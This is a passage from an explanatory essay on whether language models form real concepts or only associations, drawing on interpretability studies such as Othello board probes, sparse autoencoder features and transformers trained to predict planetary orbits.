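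What counts as helping also depends on what the model was trained to do. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would still be the best prediction of what people write, but it would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital. Williams thinks that a model that says "Warsaw" succeeds if it was trained only to predict text, but fails if people also trained it to give true answers.

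Yetman allows that a system can have a representation and still fail in using it. Someone who always holds her map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but she still has a map. On this view, a model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it may represent what the concept applies to but use the representation badly.

### Why a feature may show less than it seems to

One objection is that any good predictor will form internal variables that correlate with the world. Text about the Golden Gate Bridge differs from text about other bridges, so a system that predicts both well has to distinguish them somehow.

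Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove a version of this. They assume that text results from underlying concepts, such as its topic or tense, and that the text so far almost settles which concepts those are. Under these and some more technical assumptions, training to predict the next token produces activations of the form

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log *p*(*z*₁ | *x*), …, log *p*(*z*ₙ | *x*)] + *b*

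Here *x* is the text so far, each *z* is a concept, and *A* and *b* are fixed. So the activations are a weighted mixture of how probable each concept is, given the text.

A sceptic could therefore say that finding such variables is no sign of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz consider a similar objection about climate models. We could work out a jet stream's position from the numbers in such a model, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. The objection is a good reason not to rely on correlation alone, but it is weaker against experiments in which changing a variable changes the behaviour in the expected way, as with the Othello discs. Explaining why a system forms a variable also doesn't show that the variable isn't a concept. Children may form a concept of anger partly because it helps them predict what adults will do.

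Another objection is that researchers choose which features to look for and what to call them. Abdelwahab and colleagues say they picked their four concepts somewhat arbitrarily. A probe for envy might respond to complaints instead, unless the examples rule this out. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that the features researchers find "fall far short of human concepts", which are stable across encounters and people. When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, only a fraction of its features consistently reappear.

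This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a list of features as a list of the model's concepts, but less so for a particular feature that has passed tests of specificity and causal role. *From Found to Designed* also reports that the features that reappear tend to be the ones that matter most to how the model works.

A model can contain a good rule and still not use it, which is the objection I find hardest to answer. Beckmann and Queloz themselves describe models as a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms, including memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general procedures. The Othello model, for example, has parts that simply favour edge squares late in the game, and it seems to rely less on its representation of the board in the final moves.

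This also helps explain why believability affects models' logical reasoning. Researchers have found a circuit (a group of a model's parts that work together) that correctly processes the form of an argument, but parts that respond to the content can outweigh it. So even if researchers find the right rule inside a model, they still have to show that it produced a given answer.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

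Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets because he had worked out that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

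The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

They also trained it on the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples, each containing many solar systems:

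| Sample | Formula that best described the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The program always returns some formula, so these are probably not laws the model had stored, but they show that its predictions followed no single sensible law. The method seems sound, because the program found Newton's law in every sample when the researchers applied it to a comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities.

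In a more general test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model on 100 small artificial tasks whose correct answers were simple functions of those same quantities. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

The results for Othello were similar. Models trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with the earlier finding that an Othello model uses its representation of the board. A model may track the board well enough to choose legal moves but not rely on that representation when it learns a new task.

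*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure with orbits to how the first study represented positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two. The model never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't work out distances reliably.

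Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary coordinates with some random error added. When a model received 100 earlier positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well. The model with the longer history also predicted orbits better, so predicting them well did not require Newton's law.

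The result with two positions is less surprising than it may seem. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

A model given only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing the acceleration, which determines the force. This supports the view that good predictors form the variables their task requires. It also means researchers can't infer from accurate predictions which variables a model has formed.

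A model can fail to learn Newton's law and still be doing more than parroting. Kepler didn't have the law either, but he had the concepts of a planet and an ellipse. Lacking the law does matter when the situation changes. If another star passed close by, it would pull a planet off its ellipse, and someone who knew only about ellipses would predict the wrong path.

### Whether "concept or association" is one question

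A model can have both concepts and associations between them. Its internal state for the Golden Gate Bridge can activate the one for San Francisco, which is an association. This differs from an association between words because each state responds to many different wordings and to pictures. People may know where the bridge is in a similar way.

Even in the clock example, it would sometimes be misleading to say either that the network had the rule or that it had only memorised the sums. Partway through training, it contained both the memorised sums and a working rotation, and its answers came from a mixture of the two.

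Large models seem to keep using both general procedures and stored details, and the same model can rely mostly on one or the other depending on the task. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that matter across many kinds of input from those that matter only in particular cases. Removing the second group made models worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied passage.

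In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave real concepts invented names and taught models facts about them, such as what a thing is like or what it can do. They then tested the models with phrasings not used in training. With the same training, the models learned some concepts much better than others, and the amount they later forgot also varied widely between concepts.

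It is therefore more useful to ask about a particular concept in a particular task. A model might have a feature for haiku that responds to short, three-line poems about nature, however many syllables they have. It could then recognise most haiku but still accept one with eight syllables in the middle line. That would be enough for sorting an anthology but not for judging a haiku competition. Researchers could test a real model for this by adding a syllable to the middle line of many haiku and checking whether the feature's activation and the model's answer change.
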